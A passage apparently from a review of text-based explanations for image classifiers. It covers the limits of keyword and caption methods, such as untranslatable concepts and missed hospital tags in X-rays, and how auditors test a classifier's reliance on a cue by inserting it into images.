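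Another objection is that a classifier may use patterns for which there is no word. Text can then give only the nearest word, which may be misleading. *ConEx* offers a practical way to check for this in a study where 58 participants look at images of a concept, decide whether they recognise it, and describe it in one or two words. The researchers then measure how similar the descriptions are. If people call the same concept "fur", "grass" and "noise", a text interface should not give it a single name. It can show image regions instead, as Geng and colleagues do.

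The most serious limitation is that users can find only what they think to ask about. Starting from captions of the misclassified images reduces this problem, because the user doesn't have to supply the words. But the captioning model can also miss things. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that models trained on images from the web may write uninformative captions for medical and satellite images. A caption for an X-ray could easily leave out the hospital's tag, in which case "tag" would never become a keyword. Starting from errors also misses any shortcut that gives the right answer on all the available images (own argument).

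### Uses that the evidence supports

Text is useful for forming hypotheses. Keywords such as "cave" and "fire" suggested an explanation for errors on household objects that a table of accuracies would not have revealed. The words don't have to be faithful to the classifier at this stage, since a wrong guess wastes only the time needed to test it. The phrase about a lifted arm for dumbbells is also best treated as a guess to be tested.

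Text scores can also help people search large image collections. In the test of Text-to-Concept described earlier, a photograph with a given attribute scored higher than one without it about 80% of the time. That is accurate enough to put likely examples of "snow" near the top of a list for someone to check, but not to count the photographs that contain snow (own inference). They can then compare the classifier's accuracy on the confirmed examples with its accuracy on similar photographs without snow.

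An auditor can use text to choose which cues to test, but should base the conclusion on the classifier's own predictions. Adebayo and colleagues measure reliance on a cue by adding it to images that lack it and that the classifier doesn't assign to the class in question, then counting how many predictions change to that class. They considered a classifier reliant on the cue if more than 85% changed, and free of it if fewer than 10% did. An engineer who suspects that a classifier relies on a hospital tag could paste the tag into X-rays from other hospitals and count the changes. The tag is easy to add, but a cue such as "wetland habitat" requires careful image editing. The engineer should also make a similar edit with a different background to check that the editing itself doesn't change the prediction.
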